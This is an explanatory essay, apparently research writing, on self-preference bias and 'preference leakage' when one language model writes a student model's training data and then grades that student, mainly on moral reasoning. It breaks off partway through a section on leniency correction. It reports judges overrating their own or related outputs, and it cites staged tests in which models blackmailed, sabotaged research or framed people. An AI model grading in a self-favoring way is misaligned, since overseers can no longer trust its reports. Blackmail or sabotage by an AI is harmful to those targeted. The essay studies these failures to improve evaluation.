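# Self-preference bias when a language model grades its own fine-tuned student

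## The generator, the student and the judge

Self-preference bias is a large language model's tendency to grade its own outputs higher than their quality warrants. This has become a practical problem because developers now use language models to write training examples for other models and to grade what those models produce, work that people used to do. Often one model does both. A developer can catch a biased grade by checking it against an answer key when one exists, as in arithmetic, but moral questions rarely have one.

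Suppose a developer wants a small, cheap model to give better advice on moral problems. The developer has a large model write five thousand dilemmas, each with a worked answer. In one, a nurse discovers a colleague's dosing error, and the page-long answer discusses what the nurse owes the patient, the colleague and the hospital, then makes a recommendation. The developer trains the small model on these dilemmas and answers. The developer then gives the large model new dilemmas, each with two answers from the small model, one written before training and one after, and asks which answer reasons better. The large model picks the post-training answer four times out of five. Has the small model's moral reasoning improved?

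The large model is the generator when it writes the synthetic data and the judge when it grades. The small model is the student. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses the same division. It describes the generator and the student as probability distributions over answers, and the judge as a function that assigns an answer a score. The roles need separate names because one model can fill several of them, with only the prompt changing.

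Real projects come close to this story. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used its model Claude to write conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma. Claude drafted and revised each user's question, then answered it under instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document on how Claude should think and behave. Claude was then given the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer. Anthropic trained Claude on the finished set of about 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words). For *MET* (2026), a project on moral reasoning in several languages, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B wrote 500 scenarios and 2,500 character descriptions per language, in a format that determines the correct labels without a human annotator.

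### Training on generated text

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Its first and longest training, on an enormous amount of text, sets the internal numbers that produce those probabilities. Fine-tuning then adjusts those numbers using a much smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. Li and colleagues fine-tuned each student on 30,000 answers written by the generator.

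Chakraborty, Wang and Jurgens (2025), in *Structured Moral Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned a model of 3 billion parameters on moral reasoning written by two far larger ones. The core of their method is the standard quantity that such training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the dilemma, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the generator's worked answer, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the student assigns to that token given the dilemma and the preceding tokens of the answer. Each training step adjusts the student's parameters slightly to make the generator's tokens more probable. After enough steps, the student produces similar text on dilemmas that were not in its training data.

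The sum weights all tokens equally, whether they carry the moral point or belong to a stock opening, a bulleted layout or a closing question. The student therefore picks up the generator's style along with whatever reasoning it learns. To keep the student from merely copying surface form, Chakraborty and colleagues added a second term, absent from plain fine-tuning, that rewards agreement in meaning between the two models' reasoning.

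### How a model gives a grade

A judge is usually an ordinary language model with a grading prompt. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the practice and set out its main formats. In pairwise comparison, the judge is given a question with two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it is given one answer and returns a score, for instance out of ten. Pairwise comparison requires many more judgments as the number of models grows, since six models make 15 pairs per question and twenty make 190. Single-answer grading avoids this, but its scores can miss small differences and may shift when the judge is replaced. A judge can also be given a reference solution. On ten mathematics questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, this cut the judge's failures from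 14 in 20 to 3 in 20, but a dilemma with several defensible answers has no single reference solution.

Rubric grading replaces a single overall judgment with many small questions. *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of 1,000 moral scenarios, pairs each scenario with at least 20 criteria written by experts in moral philosophy, about 23,000 in all. One criterion might be whether the response identifies a particular person's interest in the outcome. The judge answers only yes or no to each criterion, and each has a weight from +3 (critically important) to −3 (critically detrimental). Scores range from 0, for a response that meets every negative criterion and no positive ones, to 100, for the reverse. The people who wrote the criteria therefore do much of the judging, although the model still decides whether a response meets each one.

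Developers use language models as judges partly because human judgments are expensive. For *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected human preferences on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. Annotators earned $25 an hour and took 12 minutes per pair on average, which comes to about $5 a pair and some 440 hours for the set. When *MoReBench* tested candidate judges on 7,176 yes-or-no decisions, the open-weight model GPT-oss-120b cost $1.91 and came within about a point of the best judge, which cost $156.12. Human grading is also too slow for a developer who retrains a student every few days. Older automatic metrics are a poor substitute because they count the words an answer shares with a reference text, and two excellent replies to the same question may share very few.

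Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of comparisons in which both picked a winner, while the experts agreed with one another on 81%. That result did much to make model judges respectable, but it concerned general chat and left out ties. With ties included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Mikhailov and colleagues asked for finer judgments, on five separate criteria with ties allowed, and the best of their twelve judges matched the human label 68.8% of the time. Always choosing the most common human label would have given 66.0%. The judges declared ties far less often than people did.

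### Order, length and authorship

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested for it with pairs of near-identical answers from GPT-3.5. When they swapped the order, GPT-4 kept its verdict in 65% of cases and Claude-v1 in only 24%; Claude-v1 mostly chose whichever answer came first. Newer judges do better but still show the bias. In *PRIMEAPE*, Claude Sonnet 4 kept 87% of its verdicts after a swap, but the average over twelve judges was 65%. The bias can also favor the second answer. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on order in 908 comparisons of summaries, and in 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second both times. Long texts can make position bias worse, and worked moral answers tend to be long. In one of the datasets in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output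 Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 78.7% of swapped pairs.

The usual remedy for position bias is to show the judge each pair in both orders, count a win only when the same answer wins twice, and treat every other result as a tie. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, instead averaged the judge's confidence over the two orders. Both methods double the number of calls and largely cancel position bias, but they do not cancel a preference for a particular text, because the text is the same in either position.

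Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of what the extra length adds. Zheng and colleagues took answers containing a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it only 9% of the time. In *PRIMEAPE*, judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, and people chose it in 60.2% of the same ones. Longer answers also differ in content, so that gap doesn't measure the effect of padding alone. In a before-and-after test, a student trained on thorough, page-long answers may score higher simply because it writes more than it used to.

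Controlling for order and length bias does not guarantee that a rising grade means better moral judgment. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, had a small Google model, Gemma-4 4B, write eight competing arguments on each of 156 dilemmas drawn from classic novels. The same model judged all 28 pairs of arguments in both orders, with a penalty for length, and was then trained further with its verdicts as the reward. Afterwards, on a separate set of ambiguous scenarios, reversing the order of the options changed the model's choice in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%, but its accuracy at matching fables to their morals fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. The experiment shows that a model trained on its own verdicts can become more consistent without becoming more accurate, though it used reinforcement learning rather than fine-tuning on finished answers and does not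 isolate self-preference.

Self-preference appeared in the first reports on model judges. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues, who called it self-enhancement bias, compared the win rates that judges gave with those that people gave. GPT-4 put its own win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 put its own 25% higher. But both also favored some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favor itself, and the data were limited, so Zheng and colleagues left the question open. They also noted that a controlled experiment is difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality. Three years later, Mikhailov and colleagues measured a preference of 5 to 11 percentage points in nine of twelve pairings of a judge with answers from its own model family. A student's text is one step removed from the judge's own, because the student learned from text the judge wrote.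 When this relationship inflates the student's score, Li and colleagues call the effect preference leakage.

### Two claims about improvement

The developer in the opening example might want to show that the student reasons better than it did before training, or that it reasons better than its generator. To test the first claim, the developer compares the student with its earlier version on dilemmas that were not in the training set. The second claim requires comparing the student's answers with the generator's. Evidence for the first claim doesn't support the second, because a student can improve from poor to passable and still reason much worse than the generator.

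Results from Chakraborty and colleagues support only the first claim. After fine-tuning, their 3-billion-parameter student chose the labeled moral option more often on all three datasets they tried, and closed much of the gap to larger models. They scored it against existing labels, so the accuracy figures didn't depend on a judge's preferences. They caution that the teachers' moral coherence limits the quality of what a student can learn this way.

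That bound is looser than it sounds, because a generator can write better answers than it would ordinarily give. In the Anthropic project, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice and the student was Claude Sonnet 4 with further training, so improving on its earlier version also meant improving on the generator. Kutasov and colleagues tested the model in staged scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The rate of such misconduct fell from 22% to about 1%. Without the final pass, in which Claude rewrote its answers with the constitution in view, the rate was 19%. The training seems to have taught the student to do by habit what the generator did only with prompting and a second draft. Kutasov and colleagues measured conduct. If they had instead asked Claude which essays on ethics it preferred, its answer could have reflected their likeness to its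 own writing, which is why a generator's verdict on its student is circular.

### What "reasons better" can mean to a grader

The verdict is the simplest thing to grade. If a nurse should report an error, an answer that recommends reporting it is right. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that much of the literature grades only the verdict, and that test scenarios often already highlight the morally relevant features. They propose to grade five things instead: whether a model identifies the relevant features, how much weight it gives them, what moral reasons it attaches to them, whether it reaches a coherent judgment, and whether it notices that information is missing. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, divide moral reasoning into similar steps: noticing facts, weighing considerations, and making a recommendation that fits the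 weighing.

A model can be better at one of these abilities than another, and its grades can differ accordingly. Zhu and Lazar had models write lists of criteria for judging a dilemma, as the human experts had done for *MoReBench*. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a small model, wrote lists that captured 86% of the experts' content, but its open-ended answers to the same dilemmas scored 54%. A student could therefore score much higher on an open-ended test by learning to include considerations it could already list when asked. Whether that counts as better moral reasoning depends on what the developer meant by the phrase.

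Reasoning can also be good on both sides of a dilemma. For *MoReBench*, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two groups of arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55, with no statistically significant difference. A grader of this kind can leave open whether the dilemma has a correct answer, or whether moral questions in general do, but it must still decide which considerations deserve a mention and how much each one counts.

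*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) also uses Haas and colleagues' distinction between moral performance, which means producing acceptable outputs, and moral competence, which means being able to produce them for the right reasons. A test of outputs alone faces what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem: a model may imitate the surface form of moral reasoning without having stable commitments. Fine-tuning on a generator's worked answers, token by token, efficiently teaches that surface form.

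## Why a generator's verdict on its own student is circular

When a developer trains a student on a model's worked answers and then has the same model grade the student, the model's moral standard shapes both the training answers and the grades. A rising grade reflects a better student if that standard is sound. But if the standard is faulty, training passes the fault on to the student and the judge rewards it, so the grade still rises. The developer therefore can't tell from the grade whether the student has improved or has learned the model's faults.

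This argument assumes that some answers to a dilemma are better than others, but it doesn't depend on what makes them better. A developer's standard could be the verdict careful people would reach after long reflection, or the verdict of a particular ethical theory, as long as the generator sometimes fails to meet it.

### The parts of a score

Suppose the score that judge $J$ gives to answer $y$ on dilemma $x$ is a sum of four terms:

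$$s_J(x,y) = q(x,y) + f_J(x,y) + e_J(x,y) + \varepsilon$$

The term $q$ is the answer's true quality, and $f_J$ is the extra credit the judge gives because the answer's wording and layout resemble what the judge would produce. The term $e_J$ is the error in the judge's own moral standard, positive where the judge overrates the substance of an answer and negative where it underrates it. The term $\varepsilon$ is noise that averages out over many dilemmas.

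In the case of the nurse who discovers a colleague's dosing error, the generator might give too much weight to loyalty among colleagues. An answer that recommends speaking to the colleague privately and not reporting the error would then have a positive $e_J$, regardless of its author or style. An answer that uses the generator's usual headings and closing question can have a positive $f_J$ regardless of what it recommends.

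The developer wants to know how much $q$ changed during training, but observes only the change in the whole score:

$$\Delta s = \Delta q + \Delta f + \Delta e$$

Fine-tuning makes the student write more like the generator, so $\Delta f$ is positive if the judge rewards familiarity at all. The generator's text also contains its verdicts and reasons. Where these are wrong, the student learns the errors and the judge rewards them, so $\Delta e$ is positive too. The training objective doesn't include $q$, which rises only to the extent that the generator's answers are better than the student's earlier ones. Grading 5,000 dilemmas instead of 500 reduces the noise but doesn't change the other terms.

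Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, fitted a similar model to real scores by linear regression. Leaving out an intercept and an adjustment for the criterion being graded, it is

$$\tilde S = \delta_j + \beta_j S + \gamma_j\,[\text{own answer}] + \lambda_j\,[\text{same family}] + \epsilon$$

Here $\tilde S$ is the score from judge $j$, and $S$ is a reference score for the same answer, averaged over three trained human annotators. $\delta_j$ is the judge's general leniency, and $\beta_j$ measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. Each bracket equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so at equal quality, $\gamma_j$ is how many extra points a judge gives its own answers, and $\lambda_j$ is how many it gives answers from other models in its family.

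Unlike the four-term model, the regression uses a single term, $\gamma_j$, for everything that might lead a judge to overrate its own answers, whether style or a mistaken standard. It also has no term for a student. A Mistral model fine-tuned on GPT-4o's answers is neither GPT-4o nor a member of the GPT family, so any bonus GPT-4o gave it would go into the error term.

The reference score $S$ is essential. Spiliopoulou and colleagues simulated a judge with a fixed bias toward itself and varied only the quality of its answers. When its answers were worse than its rivals', the bias offset part of the difference and the scores looked fair. When they were better, the bias looked larger than it was. Such a reference is hard to obtain for moral questions. Even on ordinary criteria such as helpfulness and completeness, the three annotators' agreement averaged 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and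 1 is perfect, although they all gave the same score 81% of the time. The project had also left out prompts that seemed overly subjective.

### One hundred dilemmas

An invented example shows how much a mistaken standard can affect grades when style plays no part. The generator answers 100 yes-or-no dilemmas and gets 80 right. There is no prose for it to find familiar, so $f_J$ is zero. When it grades other models, it marks an answer correct if it matches its own.

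The untrained model agrees with the generator on 60 of the 80 dilemmas the generator gets right, and on 8 of the 20 it gets wrong. Each dilemma has only two possible answers, so a model that disagrees with a wrong answer is right. The untrained model is therefore right on 60 + 12 = 72 dilemmas. After training, the student agrees with the generator on 76 of the 80 and 18 of the 20, so it is right on 76 + 2 = 78.

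| Model | Agrees where the generator is right (of 80) | Agrees where the generator is wrong (of 20) | Truly right | Generator's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 60 | 8 | 72 | 68 |
| Student | 76 | 18 | 78 | 94 |
| Perfect student | 80 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Generator itself | 80 | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The generator reports a rise of 26 points, from 68 to 94, when the true rise is 6. Of the 26 reported points, 16 come from correct judgments the student learned and 10 from mistakes it learned. Each copied mistake lowers the true score by one point and raises the reported score by one, so the 10 mistakes account for the 20-point gap between the two rises. The generator would give a student that was right on every dilemma a score of 80, compared with 94 for the student that copied its mistakes.

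With slightly different figures, the student's true accuracy would fall instead of rise. If the student agreed with the generator on 70 of the 80 answers the generator got right and on all 20 it got wrong, the student would be right on 70, two fewer than before training, but the generator would give it a score of 90.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) defines a judge's bias toward a model as the share of answers it wrongly accepts minus the share it wrongly rejects. The generator wrongly accepts 8 of the untrained model's 100 answers and wrongly rejects 12, a bias of −4 points. For the student, it wrongly accepts 18 and wrongly rejects 2, a bias of +16. It marks 80 of 100 answers correctly for both models, but its mistakes shift from mostly rejecting good answers to mostly accepting bad ones when it grades the student.

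High agreement with experts is therefore weaker evidence of a judge's reliability than it sounds. Dorner and colleagues proved that a judge whose marks are correct at rate $r$ can still bias a model's score by up to $1-r$ in either direction. Without further assumptions, its ranking of two models is guaranteed to be correct only when their true scores differ by more than $2(1-r)$. That gap is 40 percentage points at 80% accuracy, and 30 at the 85% that Zheng and colleagues reported for GPT-4.

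There is some experimental support for the assumption that a student copies most of its teacher's mistakes. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), large models learned from labels written by smaller ones, and the student often agreed with its supervisor noticeably more than the supervisor was right, which is possible only if the student repeated some of the supervisor's errors. In the invented example, the student agrees with the teacher on 94 answers and the teacher gets 80 right, so they share at least 14 mistakes. But the students in those experiments had more capacity than their teachers and learned from labels, so the results don't show how many moral errors a small student would pick up from worked answers.

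*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar case with real models. The study collected 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, mostly about academic and general knowledge. It then used the answers of the most accurate model from each company as an answer key to grade the other models. Each of these judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself and understated that of stronger ones. Some gave a large extra boost to models from their own company. The inflation arises because models make the same mistakes. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against a third by chance. The invented example is a severe case because two wrong answers to a yes-or-no dilemma always coincide, whereas longer answers can be wrong in different ways.

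### The direction of the bias

The generator's bias favors the claim that the student has improved but weakens the claim that it surpasses its generator. In the comparison with the untrained model, the bias raises the student's margin by 20 points, from −4 to +16. In the comparison with the generator's own answers, the generator gives itself 100 and the student 94, which widens the student's true deficit from 2 points to 6.

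The second distortion is more serious when the student is better than the generator. A student that is right on all 80 of the generator's correct answers and on five of the rest is right on 85 questions and scores 95. It still loses to the generator, which is right on only 80 but scores 100. A perfect student would be right on 20 more questions than the generator but score 20 points lower. No student can win this comparison, because even an exact copy of the generator would only tie at 100.

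Dorner and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each is right wherever the judge is right. Their other correct answers are then all on questions the judge gets wrong, so the judge marks them wrong and ranks the models in exactly the reverse of their true order. To show how this could happen, the team used GPT-4's answers as the key for a knowledge test and graded imaginary versions of Claude Sonnet, made by correcting some of its wrong answers. In a more realistic trial, Llama 3 70B graded ten leading models and scrambled their order without fully reversing it. Real students rarely meet the condition for a full reversal, since they usually get a few questions wrong that their teacher got right.

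Familiar style probably biases the verdict in the same direction. The generator's own prose should be the most familiar to it, the student's somewhat less so and the untrained model's least of all. That ordering isn't guaranteed, because a student trained on polished second drafts, as in the Anthropic project, might write answers that the generator scores above its own first attempts.

There is also a theoretical reason why improvement over a teacher can look like error to that teacher. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a student trained on a weaker model's labels and proved, under certain assumptions, that

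$$d(\text{student}, \text{truth}) \le d(\text{teacher}, \text{truth}) - d(\text{student}, \text{teacher})$$

where $d$ is the average squared difference between two sets of outputs. The last term, which they call misfit, is how far the student still departs from the labels after training. A teacher acting as judge would count all of it as the student's error, yet the inequality makes it a lower bound on the student's improvement over the teacher.

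The proof assumes that the student can represent the truth and that, among the functions it can represent, it finds the one closest to its teacher's labels. Those functions must form a convex set, meaning that any weighted average of two of them is also in the set. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification, which includes yes-or-no questions, and partly relaxes the convexity requirement by allowing an extra error term.

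A small student learning from a large generator may not meet the first assumption, and then its departures from the generator can be mistakes. In the example, six of the student's answers differ from the generator's. Four are errors and two are improvements, but the generator marks all six wrong.

### Familiar style and shared belief

Different remedies would act on $f_J$ and $e_J$. If an editor rewrites the student's answer about the nurse in plain prose, removing the headings and the closing question but keeping the advice and the reasons, the familiarity bonus $f_J$ should shrink. But a judge that overvalues loyalty will still overrate the advice. Withholding the author's name wouldn't change that, because the judge is responding to the content.

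A student and its generator can share correct beliefs as well as errors. In the example, they agree on 94 dilemmas and are both right on 76 of these, so credit for those 76 answers belongs to $q$. Only the 18 shared mistakes add undeserved credit, but a judge that grades by its own views rewards both kinds of agreement equally.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for an effect of this kind across many models. They measured similarity from multiple-choice answers, where prose style plays no part. Their measure is

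$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement between two models, weighted by the probability each gives to every option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the agreement to expect from two independent models of the same accuracy. A positive value means that they agree more than their accuracies explain. Nine judges then marked free-text answers to the same questions without an answer key. After adjustment for accuracy, every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, marked 71% of answers from its small relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was right more often on the multiple-choice version, by 51% to 41%.

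Shared belief would produce that pattern, but so could shared style, because the judges read free text and models that make similar mistakes may also write alike. Goel and colleagues note that they established only a correlation. In *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used biology and psychology questions to estimate how often two models fail together beyond what the difficulty of the questions explains. On separate questions about law and business, judges were more likely to endorse wrong answers from models with which they shared more failures, with a correlation of about 0.5. None of these questions concerned morality, so extending the result to moral error is an inference. Experiments that rewrite answers test more directly whether belief or style is responsible.

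An outside judge may also share some of the generator's errors. Kim et al. and Goel et al. each found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, even when different companies built them. A developer who picks the strongest available outside judge may therefore get one whose errors overlap with the generator's.

### What a circular grade can still show

A circular grade can be useful to a developer who has other evidence about the generator. If a student disagrees with its generator on six of 100 yes-or-no dilemmas, their accuracy can differ by at most six points. If the developer knows that the generator is right on 80, the student must be right on between 74 and 86, which is more than the untrained model's 72. The grade measures how closely the student imitates the generator, and the developer needs independent evidence that the generator is good to conclude that the student has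 improved.

The example also made the generator more rigid than a real judge need be. It marked every answer by the verdict it would have given itself, but a judge reads the answer first and may notice a flaw that it would have committed in its own writing. Let $c$ be the share of the 20 troublesome dilemmas on which the generator marks correctly despite its own wrong verdict. Assume that $c$ is the same for good and bad answers, and that second thoughts do no harm on the other 80. The scores become:

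- untrained model: $68 + 4c$
- student: $94 - 16c$
- perfect student: $80 + 20c$
- generator's own answers: $100 - 20c$

At $c = 0$ these are the original scores, and at $c = 1$ they are the true ones. The perfect student outscores the imitator once $c$ passes about 0.39, and the generator's own answers once $c$ passes 0.5. The 0.5 threshold applies to any student that keeps all of the generator's correct answers and adds to them. The generator will rate such a student above itself only if, when judging, it is right on more than half of the dilemmas it gets wrong when answering.

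Whether the generator can recognize a student's answer as better than its own depends on why its own answer went wrong. If its answer about the nurse overlooked that the patient was due another dose that night, a student's answer may supply that fact, and the generator may well treat it as important. Such cases are plausible because the small model that Zhu and Lazar tested could list many considerations that its own answers left out. But if the generator considered everything and gave loyalty too much weight, an answer that weighs loyalty correctly will look mistaken to it. The better answer would win only if its argument changed that weighing enough to make up for any unfamiliarity in its style.

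A written standard could help in the same way. Claude's second drafts in the Anthropic project suggest that a model can apply a principle when asked, even if it neglects that principle by default. A judge with the constitution in its prompt might therefore catch more of its own errors. But it would inherit any fault in the document and would still have to decide what the principles require when they conflict.

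Results from mathematics suggest that the threshold of one half is hard to meet. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025), models chose between their own solution and another model's. Qwen2.5-72B was the strongest solver in the experiment, but on a set of 500 mathematics problems, it still chose its own solution 86% of the time when that solution was wrong and the rival's was right. It picked the rival's or declared a tie in the other 14% of these cases. The comparison with $c$ is loose because the judge could see its own solution, and longer reasoning before the verdict reduced the problem.

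Judging can be much easier than generating when there is a procedure for checking answers. Finding the prime factors of a large number is hard, but multiplying proposed factors to check them is easy. Tests can check a program, and a proof checker can verify each step of a formal proof. The generator's mistaken standard doesn't affect the results of these procedures. They also let researchers measure a judge's errors. Chen and colleagues could count harmful choices only because the problems had known answers.

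Parts of a moral answer allow similar checks. A judge can verify that the answer mentions the patient, gets the hospital's rules right and doesn't contradict itself. For these parts, judging may well be easier than writing. But to decide whether the patient's right to know outweighs a promise to a colleague, the judge has to make the same moral judgment that writing the answer required. No test suite can settle that question, and running the generator a second time applies the same standard.

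A developer can instead use verdicts from people whose judgment they trust. With enough of these verdicts, the developer can estimate a judge's bias and subtract it. Dorner and colleagues proved that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such correction can cut the number of trusted verdicts needed by more than half. If a developer would need 1,000 expert verdicts to measure a student that has surpassed its generator, they would still need at least 500 after adding the generator as a judge.

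### What the definition of preference leakage covers

Li and colleagues define preference leakage by comparing two judges on the same student. In slightly simplified notation, leakage occurs when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[S_J(y_S \mid x)\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[S_{J'}(y_S \mid x)\big]$$

where $y_S$ is the student's answer to prompt $x$, and the average runs over prompts and answers. Judge $J$ is related to the generator and judge $J'$ is not. The two must be about equally good at assessing quality. A judge counts as related if it is the generator itself, if either model was developed from the other or trained on its outputs, or if both belong to the same model family.

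In the four-term model, both judges score the same answers, so true quality cancels and the noise averages out. The difference that remains is

$$(f_J - f_{J'}) + (e_J - e_{J'})$$

Li and colleagues attribute the inflated scores to what they call spurious features that the student inherits from the generator, such as style, format and wording. These features are a real part of the problem, and the part that researchers can most easily manipulate. But this explanation leaves out moral mistakes that the student inherits and the related judge shares.

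The inequality can still reveal a moral mistake, provided the outside judge doesn't make the same one. In the example of the 100 dilemmas, suppose an outside judge is also right on 80, with its errors spread evenly over the student's right and wrong answers. It gives the student 66.8 on average, while the generator gives 94. The inequality holds by about 27 points, even though style plays no part. That gap overstates the student's inflation, which is 16 points, because the outside judge's own errors lower the student's score below the true 78. The outside judge does get the direction of change right, since it scores the untrained model at 63.2 and so reports a rise of 3.6 points, compared with a true rise of 6.

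Now suppose the outside judge is wrong on the same 20 dilemmas as the generator and also gives the student 94. The shared moral error cancels out when the two scores are compared, so there is no leakage under the definition, even though the student is still overrated by 16 points.

Requiring the judges to be equally good at assessing quality raises the same difficulty. A developer can use an answer key to check this on arithmetic, but checking it on moral questions takes trusted verdicts, and the developer turned to a model as judge because there were none. Differences in leniency can also mislead, since a related judge that gives every model high marks satisfies the inequality without favoring any of them. The $\delta_j$ term in the regression of Spiliopoulou and colleagues removes that effect, but only with reference scores.

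Adding more outside judges helps to the extent that their errors differ. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. By the usual formula for correlated measurements, ten such judges provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones ($10/(1 + 9 \times 0.21)$). Comparing the judges with one another would not reveal a moral error that all ten share.

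## Studies that hold the answer fixed and change the judge

To measure self-preference without an answer key, researchers have several models answer the same questions, then have every model grade all the answers. An answer's quality stays the same no matter who grades it, so if the model that wrote an answer ranks it higher than other judges do, its quality can't explain the difference.

These studies still have to rule out leniency. Suppose a model gives its own advice to the nurse 8 out of 10, and the other judges give the same advice 7. The model may be favoring itself, or it may give every answer an extra point. Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Composition, Not Conversation*, describe a raw score as a mixture of the answer's quality, the judge's leniency and the judge's bias toward the writer. Leniency can be removed by subtracting each judge's average score, or by having judges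 rank the answers, since a lenient judge can't rank every answer higher.

### Eight models rank one another's medical answers

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models rank each other's answers along with their own. Two models each came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Qwen family. Each model answered 620 questions that practicing US physicians had submitted to the OpenEvidence platform, covering 30 specialties. As a judge, each model saw all eight answers to a question at once, in random order and without the names of the models that wrote them. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on five criteria, such as accuracy and completeness, and then ranked the eight from best to worst with no ties. The ranking didn't have to follow the scores.

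The main measure, which the team calls Answer Rank Bias, compares two placings of the same answer:

$$\text{bias} = \bar r_{\text{others}} - r_{\text{own}}$$

Here $r_{\text{own}}$ is the rank a model gives its own answer, with 1 the best, and $\bar r_{\text{others}}$ is the average rank the other judges give that answer. If the seven other judges rank an answer fifth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +3.

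The bias averaged +1.22 places across all judges and questions, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.18 to 1.26. An answer in a list of eight can move at most seven places. All eight judges favored their own answers, by +0.32 to +2.94 places. Correcting for presentation order did not change the average, and the bias persisted when judges had no rubric and when they saw the writers' names.

The table adds two other measures. Score bias is the score a judge gives its own answers minus the average score the other judges give them. Win rate is how often a judge ranks its own answer above a rival's. The average places follow from the win rates and the rank bias.

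| Judge | Own answers' place, by own judge | Same answers' place, by the others | Answer Rank Bias | Score bias | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
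| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

A judge's win rate for its own answers reflects both its bias and the quality of those answers. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of rivals, but the other judges also placed them near the top. A judge can also favor its own answers while giving them a low win rate. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answers above only 30.2% of rivals, but the other judges ranked them even lower.

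Raw scores mix bias with leniency. GPT-5.6 Terra's rankings show the second-largest self-preference bias of the eight judges, yet it scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did. That gap would look like bias against itself to a developer who saw only the scores, but Terra was a strict judge and gave its rivals even lower marks.

Rank bias is limited too, because an answer can't rank higher than first. The other judges ranked Opus's answers 2.0 on average, so Opus's bias could be at most about one place, and it was measured at 0.97. Opus's fourth place in the table therefore doesn't show that it is less biased than the GPT models.

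The bias depended far more on the judge than on the medical specialty. It averaged from +0.91 in radiology to +1.54 in family medicine, and these differences were no larger than chance would produce. Ansari and colleagues also found that judges ranked the two answers from their own model family an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. That average includes each judge's ranking of its own answers, so it doesn't show that models favor others in their family.

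A second experiment used 200 patient scenarios from clinical teaching cases. Each of the eight models played the clinician for four turns, while a Mistral model played the patient. The judges then ranked the conversations after two, four, six and eight turns. The average bias was between +0.53 and +0.62 places, smaller than for the single answers, and showed no clear trend with length. Qwen 3.5 122B's conversations ranked first of eight after two turns and last after eight, and their win rate fell from 72.6% to 29.9%. Qwen still ranked its own conversations higher than the other judges did at every length.

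Ansari and colleagues published before finishing their blinded physician review, so their results show how the models' rankings differ but not which rankings a physician would endorse.

### Correcting scores for leniency

When judges give scores, researchers can remove leniency by subtraction. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *K-Bench*, compare how far a judge scores itself above other models with how far its peers do:

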